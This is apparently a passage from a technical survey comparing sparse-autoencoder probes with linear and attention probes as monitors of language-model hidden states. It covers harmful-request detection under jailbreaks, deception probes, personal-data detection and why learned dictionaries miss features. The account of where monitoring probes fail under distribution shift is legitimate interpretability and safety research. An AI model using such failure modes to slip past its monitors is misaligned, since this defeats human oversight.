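A supervised probe can find only the property its labels describe, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so its entries may include properties that no researcher had considered. Cunningham and colleagues describe the most ambitious version of this idea, a complete list of a model's features that would let developers guarantee the model has no dangerous behaviours such as deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that SAEs can be useful for open-ended discovery even where they don't improve the prediction of a known property.

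An interpretable entry is not necessarily evidence of something the model has learned. In one comparison described in the survey, SAEs trained on language models with random weights had similar interpretability scores to SAEs trained on real models in several of the settings tested. Some interpretable entries may therefore reflect patterns in the text that remain in an untrained network. Such entries can still suggest useful properties to monitor.

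Once an entry has suggested the property, a researcher can label examples of it and train an ordinary probe. Finding such properties is therefore a reason to train SAEs, even if the final monitor doesn't use sparse codes.

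## Do sparse autoencoders improve probes in practice?

In most direct comparisons, SAE probes have not been more accurate than a good baseline, even though they can draw boundaries that no weighted sum of the hidden state can. The clearest exception is a detector of personal data at the Japanese technology company Rakuten. SAE probes have also beaten baselines that use only the last token, but much of that advantage disappears when the baseline uses the whole text too.

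### Adding SAE probes to the available methods

Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that sparse codes would help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because an SAE probe has far fewer weights to learn. They tested this on their 113 datasets, using published SAEs for Gemma-2-9B.

Each SAE probe reads the *k* code entries that differ most between the classes. To choose SAEs, the team first tried every one available for layer 20. Code length hardly mattered. Probes did better with a larger *k* and with less sparse SAEs, which keep more entries active at once. For the main experiments, the team used the least sparse SAE at each of three code lengths and set *k* to 16 or 128. They based these choices on test scores, which slightly favours the SAE probes.

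Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test set would reward whichever side had more attempts. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a researcher who has to pick a method before seeing any test results:

1. Train logistic regression and the four other baseline classifiers on the hidden states.
2. Pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on the test data.
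3. Add the SAE probes to the five methods and pick again in the same way.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

A positive difference means having SAE probes available helped the researcher. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training texts, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

Adding SAE probes to the candidates can make the result worse because validation scores are noisy. With about 200 validation texts and an AUC near 0.9, chance alone moves a score by about 0.02, so an SAE probe that is really 0.02 worse than the best baseline will sometimes look better and get picked. Adding several SAE probes increases this risk. But the team also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse on average, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the result.

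They then made the task harder in three ways. They cut the training set to as few as 2 texts, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. For the tests with scarce data and those with unbalanced data, they repeated the procedure above. Flipped labels also make the validation scores unreliable, so for that test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful gain at any setting.

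The procedure picked SAE probes more often in these conditions, on up to 40 datasets. Many of those picks are little evidence that SAE probes were better, because with a handful of training texts most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

The average results fall far short of the large gain that the formula for difference-of-means probes predicted when entries match the concept well and labels are few. Either the entries match most concepts poorly, or a few labels are not enough to find the right entries. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

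The team repeated these four tests on Llama-3.1-8B. SAE probes again brought no improvement on average, although they did better on a few datasets. In a comparison of eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, later designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### New languages and new jailbreaks

Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression handled distribution shift better overall than SAE probes, even though a probe that uses only a few relevant entries would seem to have less room to pick up misleading cues. They used eight datasets, training each probe on the original texts and testing it on 300 shifted ones. For three datasets, they translated the texts into other languages. For three about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two came from GLUE-X,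 a collection of harder versions of standard language tests.

To find out why, the team took three datasets on which the SAE probe did badly and reduced the probe to its eight most important entries. A language model ranked these entries by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the team removed the least relevant first. If the probe had relied on misleading entries, removing them should have helped. Removing entries raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it didn't help with recognising politicians.

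These gains are much smaller than the losses from the shift. For "living room", the most relevant entry responds mainly to English, so on the French texts it did no better than the entry that the language model ranked last, whose description concerns laboratory equipment.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful requests. Two of them also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two results are not fully independent. Their probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a user wanted help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing. The 4,046 training prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

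The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making prompts harmless, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capital letters.

A linear probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 1.0 on new prompts similar to the training prompts and 0.999 on prompts from a shifted distribution. A probe on a single entry of the SAE code could not fit the training data. SAE probes that used about 20 entries were nearly perfect on the familiar kind of prompt but did worse than the linear probe on the shifted prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of that gap.

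Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on hidden states that the SAE had rebuilt from its codes. This probe can draw on every entry, so a shortage of entries can't explain its errors. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on shifted prompts. On the shifted prompts, it put about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed for the shifted prompts but not for the familiar ones.

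The baseline was almost perfect, so this experiment could show a loss from using SAEs but hardly a gain. The baseline also benefited from an SAE. When the team looked for the SAE's code entries that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, they found one for question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on those differences and done worse on the shifted prompts.

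In both studies, SAEs were clearly useful only for finding such faults, and they were not required even for that. In the study of 113 datasets, the team first used SAE code entries to find the wrong labels in CoLA and the punctuation cue in the ChatGPT texts. Logistic regression then also revealed both faults, though the SAEs made the search easier. Smith and colleagues think other methods would probably have revealed the faults they found too, given more time.

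They decided to make SAE research a lower priority for now, partly because of these results and partly because of other negative findings. For instance, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

### Reading every token

A simple way to summarize a whole text with sparse codes is to take each entry's highest strength across its tokens. If an entry responds to insults, its maximum shows whether the text contains one. As noted earlier, taking the maximum works poorly on hidden states.

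In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, letting SAE probes read all the tokens helped less once the baselines could do the same. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the SAE probe beat the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probe read all the tokens and the baseline still read only the last one, that share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the team added attention probes, which also read all the tokens, to the baselines. These percentages correspond to one, nine and four of the 46 datasets for which the appendix gives separate results.

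The table shows the AUC on five of the harder datasets. The middle column gives the best of six SAE probes, which differ in the SAE they use and in how they combine the tokens. Choosing the best one by its test score favours the SAEs.

| Property | Baseline, last token | Best SAE probe | Baseline, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in New York City is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
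| Tweet expresses sadness | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Medical text concerns a digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The SAE probe beats the last-token baseline on all five tasks, but it beats the attention probe on only two, by 0.002 on happiness and 0.031 on digestive diseases. On digestive diseases, another baseline, which joins compressed hidden states from all the tokens, scores 0.677, which is 0.009 below the SAE probe.

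A weak baseline may also explain why Bricken and colleagues saw a small gain from SAE probes in their work on biological weapons. They took the maximum of each code entry across tokens. For their baseline, they did the same with each entry of the hidden state, which probably made the baseline less accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the data. The gain may also be specific to that dataset.

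Tillman and Mossing obtained a more favourable result for SAEs at OpenAI. They trained an SAE on GPT-4o with about half a million code entries, of which 64 are active on each token. They took each entry's maximum over the text and kept the 1,000 entries that best separated the classes. They then trained probes on these to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

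These SAE probes generally had a higher AUC than ordinary probes on the last token. The exception was sentiment, where they did worse when training data was limited. Tillman and Mossing think the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. The test for harassment had only 149 positive texts, so small differences there could be due to chance.

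The study did not include attention probes, so the gain could come from reading all the tokens rather than from sparse codes. Another of its experiments supports this explanation. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on the values that the encoder computes before it sets most of them to zero. The AUC was about the same without this last step, which makes the code sparse and should remove interference. But taking the maximum over tokens is also a non-linear step, and it may have removed some of the interference.

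Tillman and Mossing also tested how well probes for harassment and violence carried over from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new texts than ordinary probes that had been equally accurate on familiar texts, mainly when the language changed. Probes applied after asking the model a question matched or beat ordinary probes in all four cases, and combining them with sparse codes did not improve them substantially. They therefore recommend SAE probes mainly for developers who cannot make the extra run of the model that a question requires.

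### Looking up a concept by its description

An SAE could also detect a concept without labelled examples, if a researcher can find an entry whose description matches the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The benchmark also covers steering, which means changing a model's hidden states so that its output involves a given concept.

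Wu and colleagues took each concept from the published description of an SAE entry and had GPT-4o mini write texts that involve it. Supervised methods, such as linear probes and the difference of means, learned each concept from 144 labelled examples. The test included difficult negative examples that use a related word in another sense. If the concept were river banks, for example, such a text could be about a bank that lends money. Each method scored every token in a text, and the highest of these scores became the score for the text.

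The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and SAEs were not competitive. This is useful to anyone who wants to skip the labelling, since 144 examples written by a cheap language model were enough to outperform the SAEs. But it is weaker evidence about SAE probes, because the supervised methods had labels for each concept and the SAEs were trained without any.

The result also depends on the quality of the descriptions. For example, the entry for places in Italy was mistakenly described as being about researchers. In a test like this one, GPT-4o mini would have written about researchers, and the entry would have stayed mostly inactive even though it detects Italy very well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) greatly improved the SAE results by choosing and naming entries with labelled data, although for steering rather than reading.

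### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

SAE probes did better than other probes in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a personal data detector. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Missing personal data was a more serious mistake than flagging text that wasn't personal data. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained the detector only on messages that a language model had written, but it had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

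The probes read a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside Rakuten's main model, and classify every token. Goodfire trained an SAE on English and Japanese web text, then tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on both the sparse codes and the hidden states. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. A random forest worked best on the codes, and XGBoost worked best on the hidden states. The team also tested attention probes and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the same task.

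On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than the baseline or attention probes did, and its performance fell less from synthetic to real messages. The fine-tuned DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probe when a method had to mark exactly the right tokens, and better when marking at least half of the tokens in a name or address was enough.

Goodfire also reports an F1 score of 96% for the SAE probe, compared with 51% for asking Llama 3.1 8B directly to find the personal data. This gap shows the value of probing rather than of sparse codes, because the baseline probes use the same hidden states. The SAE probe was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger language models with comparable accuracy, but Goodfire acknowledges that any probe on the small model would save as much.

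The team was surprised that SAE probes did better than the baselines, and suggests four possible reasons:

- The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies.
- The SAE has eight times as many entries as the hidden state, while most earlier ones had about 32 times as many. A larger SAE may split a concept across more entries, which could make a probe with little training data less reliable on new texts.
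- The probes classify single tokens and not whole texts.
- Much of the data is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well than English.

The evidence on the size of the SAE is mixed. The smallest SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used has fewer than five times as many entries as Gemma's hidden state, and it gave no advantage when they flipped labels. But for their shifted datasets they used an SAE about 37 times as large as the hidden state, so its size could have contributed to the poor results.

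The explanation based on Japanese has more support. On synthetic messages, SAE probes beat the baselines when the data was in Japanese or in both languages, but not when it was only in English. This comparison is imperfect because Goodfire used a different SAE for each language and a different version of Llama for Japanese. Still, an SAE can learn features from unlabelled Japanese web text, whereas a baseline probe learns only from its labelled examples.

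The language of the labelled data may also explain why SAE probes did well here but badly in the other multilingual tests. Kantamneni and colleagues, as well as Tillman and Mossing, trained probes on English texts and tested them on other languages, so an entry that responds only to English wording didn't help. Rakuten trained its detector on labelled examples in both languages, so it could use separate entries for each.

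The choice of classifier may also have favoured the sparse codes. XGBoost uses decision trees, which split on one number at a time. This suits sparse codes, whose entries each stand for a concept, better than hidden states, which spread information over many entries. On the 113 datasets, logistic regression on hidden states usually did better than XGBoost. Goodfire found XGBoost better, but if it compared the classifiers on synthetic messages, XGBoost may only have been better at fitting the peculiarities of those messages. The attention probes, which don't use trees, held up better on real messages than the XGBoost probe, but not as well as the SAE probe.

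Goodfire also deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data, and SAE probes generally did better than the baselines, even in English. The wrong label was always another kind of personal data, for example an address marked as a name. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a different mistake, in which a property is wrongly labelled as present or absent, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

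Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result too, and outsiders can't repeat the test on Rakuten's private messages. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which suggests that they worked well enough in practice but doesn't show that they were the most accurate option. Goodfire argues for probes over a fine-tuned model because a developer who already runs the small model can add more detectors with almost no extra computation, without affecting the existing ones. Baseline probes share this advantage, but Goodfire claims that SAE probes also let developers inspect the entries to check for misleading cues.

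### Does using one layer put SAE probes at a disadvantage?

Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 to suit their baselines, which could be unfair to SAE probes. Suppose a model has a single feature for hate speech at layer 12, but at layer 20 it spreads the same information over hundreds of features, each only weakly related to hate speech. An SAE probe with 16 or 128 entries would miss much of the information, while a baseline probe could still combine all the numbers in the hidden state. In a fairer test, researchers would choose from several layers for each kind of probe.

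Testing only layer 20 could understate how much SAEs help, but the effect is probably small. *AxBench* covered two layers in each model, and SAEs were still not competitive. In the harmful-intent experiment, the probe on rebuilt hidden states could use every entry and still did worse on new prompts, which suggests another cause for the weak results. SAE probes did well in Tillman and Mossing's study, even though it used the same layer, about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o, for all four properties. SAEs could still help on individual datasets, particularly those for which layer 20 is a poor choice.

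### The comparisons side by side

The last column of the table gives the result for SAEs relative to the baselines in the same row.

| Study | Task | Shift | Baseline | Outcome for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 yes-or-no datasets | None | Best of five classifiers | Slight average loss when added; picked on 14 datasets |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | The same, with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data | None | Best of five classifiers; logistic regression for mislabelled data | No meaningful average gain |
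| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight of the datasets | Other languages, altered names, harder texts | Logistic regression | Worse overall |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Reading all tokens | None | Last-token and attention probes | Better on 8.7% of datasets |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | New sources and jailbreaks | Linear probe | Nearly equal on familiar prompts, worse on new ones |
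| Wu and colleagues | 500 concepts per layer | Difficult negatives added to the test | Difference of means and other supervised methods | Not competitive |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence, wrong answers, sentiment | None | Last-token linear probe | Generally better, except on sentiment with little data |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence | Other languages; messages and conversations | Last-token linear probe | Worse in two of four cases |
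| Goodfire | Personal data | Synthetic to real messages | XGBoost and attention probes | Better |
| Goodfire | Personal data | Synthetic to real messages | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Equal on exact matches, worse on partial ones |

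## Why do learned sparse representations fall short of the theory?

Although sparse decoding can in theory recover features that no weighted sum can read, SAE probes seldom beat good baselines. The cause could be an SAE's one-step encoder or its dictionary, which may contain the wrong directions. To find out, researchers have tested SAEs on artificial hidden states built from features they chose.

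### Experiments with known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give each feature a random direction and build hidden states by adding up *k* of these directions, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1. In a typical experiment, 10 of 100 features are active at once, and the hidden state has 47 entries.

As in the three-feature example, the task is to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5, and only the combinations of features in the test data are new. In the training data, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list. In the test data, it is always active and occurs only with features from the second half. It is stronger than 0.5 in half of the test cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

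The main methods differ in where the dictionary comes from and how they find the code:

| Method | Dictionary | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, true dictionary | Supplied by the researchers | FISTA, run afresh for each hidden state |
| Sparse coding, learned dictionary | Learned by alternating between codes and dictionary | FISTA |
| SAE | Learned together with the encoder | One encoder step |
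| SAE dictionary with per-sample inference | Copied from a trained SAE | FISTA |
| Linear probe | None | None |

When the same kind of classifier is trained on each method's output, sparse coding with the true dictionary is about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there are 50 features or 10,000. The hidden states therefore contain the information, and per-sample inference can extract it.

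Sparse coding with a learned dictionary beats the linear probe only when there are few features. It reaches 92% accuracy with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but falls behind when there are many more. (The paper's conclusion puts the limit at 1,000 features instead of 500.) SAE codes have no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

A classifier can predict one label well from a poor code, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also match each true feature to one code entry and average the correlations between their strengths. A perfect code scores 1. Sparse coding with the true dictionary scores at least 0.95 according to the paper's main text, but at least 0.83 according to its conclusion. With a learned dictionary, the score drops to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. The drop is about the same on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the dictionary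 is poor in general rather than fitted to the training combinations. SAEs do markedly worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

More training data helps sparse coding much more than it helps SAEs. With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raises the correlation for sparse coding from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs level off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and the correlation for a JumpReLU SAE falls from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

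A shortage of data may nevertheless explain much of the failure with many features. In the experiments that vary the number of features, the training set stays at 5,000 examples with 10 active features each. With 500 features, each is active in about 100 examples, but with 5,000 features, in only about 10. In the experiment with 100 features, sparse coding also succeeded at about 100 examples per feature and did poorly at about 10. Developers train real SAEs on far more data, so these results don't show that learning a large dictionary is impossible.

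### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor in SAEs. They keep each SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, this should greatly improve the codes, but their correlation with the true features stays between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most SAEs. Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary scores 0.75 to 0.95 when there are few features. The SAE's dictionary directions have about the right lengths, but many point the wrong way.

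The paper's appendix shows that the encoder matters too. The main comparison used one fixed sparsity penalty for FISTA. With a better penalty, replacing the encoder with FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 in one test with 5,000 features, still far below the 0.95 possible with the true dictionary.

TopK SAEs are a clearer exception, because with 100 features they learn a good dictionary but their encoder is inaccurate. About the dictionary, 90% of a TopK SAE's directions are close to the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reaches a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the entries that the SAE's own encoder turns on are correct.

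Making the encoder more flexible doesn't necessarily help. In the example with three features in two dimensions, an encoder with an added hidden layer of 256 units recovered the combinations from training almost perfectly, but it encoded every new combination as one of those. FISTA avoids this error because it has no trained encoder.

With 5,000 features, none of the SAEs comes close to matching the theory. Only 10 features are active, but a ReLU SAE turns on about 120 entries, of which about one is correct. A TopK SAE turns on the right number, but only 3% of them are correct, compared with 0.2% for a random choice.

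### A small gain on real hidden states

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested sparse coding on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The table shows the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the codes or directly on the hidden states.

| Model | Learned sparse coding | Linear probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
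| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 95.62% | 94.63% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beats the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the linear probe is 0.17 percentage points on both models, or fewer than two texts in a thousand. Computing each code took 200 iterations of FISTA, and so small a gain would hardly justify that much computation in a monitor.

The SAEs in the Pythia experiment may have performed poorly because they were trained on only 50,000 tokens of text, while SAE developers often use hundreds of millions. The test also holds out no combinations of concepts, so it doesn't measure performance on unseen combinations, where the theory predicts the largest benefit.

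### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

SAE developers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs hidden states. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the true features. They built artificial hidden states with 100 entries, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 entries and about 20 active at once. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

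The experiment tested four designs: TopK; JumpReLU; BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of hidden states together; and Matryoshka, which arranges its entries in a hierarchy. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variation in the hidden states.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

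This shows how reconstruction can look good when most of the dictionary is wrong. In these data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by learning them and approximating the rest. If an SAE finds only that 8%, every feature it has learned occurs in at least 3% of inputs, while monitors are usually meant to detect something much rarer.

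However, the test is demanding. The hidden states had only about half as many entries as non-linear recovery needed in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. By the same standard, 4,096 entries are more than enough for the earlier example of 100 active features out of a million, so a real model could be an easier case. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that 100 dimensions can be enough to learn the dictionary.

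### How much of a probing score comes from learning?

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real hidden states and asked how well an SAE performs if part of it never learns. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 entries on 500 million tokens and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
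- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and stay fixed, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns show the accuracy of probes using the one or five code entries that best separate the classes. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Variation explained | One entry | Five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
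| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

With a random dictionary, the best single entry scores 0.69, only 0.03 less than the best entry in the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance, and the benchmark uses the best one. A score of about 0.7 on this test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

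The frozen decoder is only a partly random baseline for probing, because probes use the code, and the encoder that produces the code was trained. The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline. It scores 0.64, so random weights alone account for a little over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Training accounts for the rest, which is not negligible.

The soft-frozen version's high scores are weak evidence that random directions are enough, because its dictionary can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one. For two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity is only about 0.02 in magnitude.

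Trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-entry probes, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing. They recommend reporting results for the restricted versions alongside any new design. The same control would show how much of the small gain from sparse coding depends on the learned dictionary.

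### What SAEs leave out

A probe on sparse codes can also do worse because the SAE has lost information. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the residual, or reconstruction error, of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the hidden state with a linear map. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. It should have failed if the SAEs missed only random noise.

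Missing features would produce this pattern. If an SAE has no entry for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. If we can compute the strength as a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, a linear map can predict this part of the error. A baseline probe can then use the feature, but a probe on the SAE's codes may not be able to. This could be why the linear probe on rebuilt hidden states did worse at detecting harmful requests from new sources.

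Shrinkage of the feature strengths is not the main explanation. The rebuilt hidden states were about 10% shorter than the real ones. If the SAE had only shrunk them, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the hidden state, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

Larger SAEs reduce the linearly predictable part of the error, as expected if they learn some of the missing features. But in the middle layers, the rest of the error stays about the same size as the SAE grows, if the number of active entries is held fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that this remaining error doesn't consist of missing features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variation unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the predictable part. That difference is small, and in some other layers the remaining error did shrink as SAEs grew, so it is uncertain whether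 larger SAEs will hit a limit.

Engels and colleagues ran a test similar to that of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, but on published SAEs of real models instead of artificial data. They kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a per-sample method. This reduced the unexplained variation by only 3% to 5%, so a better encoder alone helps little here too.

### Do different training runs find the same features?

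If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two training runs on the same data should produce the same dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that SAEs learn different features even when only the random starting weights differ. The training process may contribute to this. Korznikov and colleagues followed an SAE that explained 80% of the variation after only 5% of the training steps, when most dictionary directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86%. If many sets of directions rebuild the hidden states almost equally well, the dictionary an SAE learns will depend on where training starts.

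Probe accuracy also varies between runs. In the experiments with restricted SAEs, the single-entry accuracy of fully trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.026 to 0.039 across three runs. That is about as large as the gap between the trained SAE and the one with a random dictionary, so a comparison based on a single run can easily mislead.

Peng and colleagues ask when only one dictionary is possible. They assume that each hidden state is a sum of at most *K* out of *M* feature directions, multiplied by positive strengths, and that the directions are different enough for every sparse code to be recoverable. They also assume that the inputs include every combination of *K* features, with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, they prove that any other dictionary that describes every hidden state exactly has a cost:

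- It cannot manage with fewer than *K* active entries per input.
- If it has fewer than *M* entries in total, some inputs need at least 2*K* active entries.
- If it has exactly *M* entries and never needs more than *K*, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

They illustrate this with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the single word "sidewalktree" for both. This saves a word when both are present, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", while a dictionary with separate words for trees and sidewalks would need only one.

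Real text cannot satisfy the theorem's assumption about combinations of features. With 100 active features out of a million, there are far more combinations than any collection of texts could contain. Some combinations are also impossible, since a text cannot be both entirely in French and entirely in Japanese. The theorem's guarantee of a unique dictionary therefore does not apply to existing models.

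A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to contain every feature. If the training data sometimes separate each pair of features and the sparsity is set correctly, a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible will contain the most common features, and a larger one will add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

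- About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs, which had only narrower versions of them, and returned in larger ones.

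These results are better evidence of real features than good reconstruction is, because independently chosen random directions would almost never match in so many dimensions. They suggest that part of an SAE's dictionary is stable and part depends on the training run or the data. But embedding models differ from the models that most monitors are used on, and a stable feature isn't necessarily useful for monitoring.

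The theorem is also consistent with the results on artificial data, where SAEs found only the most common features. Those SAEs had enough entries for all 3,200 features, so the best possible error was close to zero. An SAE that leaves 29% of the variation unexplained is far from that. The theory describes what a nearly optimal dictionary would contain, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

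### Encoders with more than one step

Some researchers have tried to improve SAEs by using encoders that correct their errors. A matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) finds the dictionary direction that best matches the hidden state, records its strength and subtracts its contribution. It then repeats these steps on what is left.

In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, feature 1 had strength 0.4 and feature 2 had strength 1, and a one-step ReLU encoder missed feature 1. Matching pursuit first picks feature 2, with strength 0.8. After subtracting it, the measurement along direction 1 rises from −0.1 to 0.3, so the next step finds feature 1. Matching pursuit has found both features, but it gives feature 2 a strength of 0.8 instead of 1 and feature 1 a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.4, because it doesn't revise its earlier choices. For the same reason, it can't remove an entry it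 picked by mistake.

Vompa proposes an alternative, the IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding. It starts with the code from a TopK encoder. Each round then measures the residual along every direction, adjusts all the strengths together and keeps only the *k* largest. In the same example, with a step size of 1, three rounds give strengths of 0.375 and 0.95, and further rounds approach the true values. The encoder can drop a wrong entry in a later round, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on how many features are active.

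Vompa compared these designs, each with 32 active entries, on CLIP, which processes images, and on the language model Qwen3-4B. The added loss is the increase in the model's prediction error when rebuilt hidden states replace the real ones.

| Encoder | CLIP, variation explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variation explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
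| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

Both designs clearly improve on TopK for images. On the language model, MP-SAE cuts the added loss by more than half, but IHT-SAE barely helps with 4 rounds and does harm with 16. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely strong activations in the language model. Matching pursuit subtracts these first, so they don't distort its search for weaker features. On Qwen3-4B, every encoder explains almost the same share of the variation, but the added loss differs threefold, which is another reason not to judge SAEs by reconstruction alone.

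These gains are consistent with the finding that replacing an encoder helps little, because Engels and colleagues kept the old dictionary. Vompa trained a new dictionary with each encoder, so a better encoder could also lead to better directions. On CLIP, MP-SAE left 21% less variation unexplained than TopK did. But Vompa measured reconstruction and added loss, not probe accuracy, so we don't yet know whether the improved codes would help a monitor.

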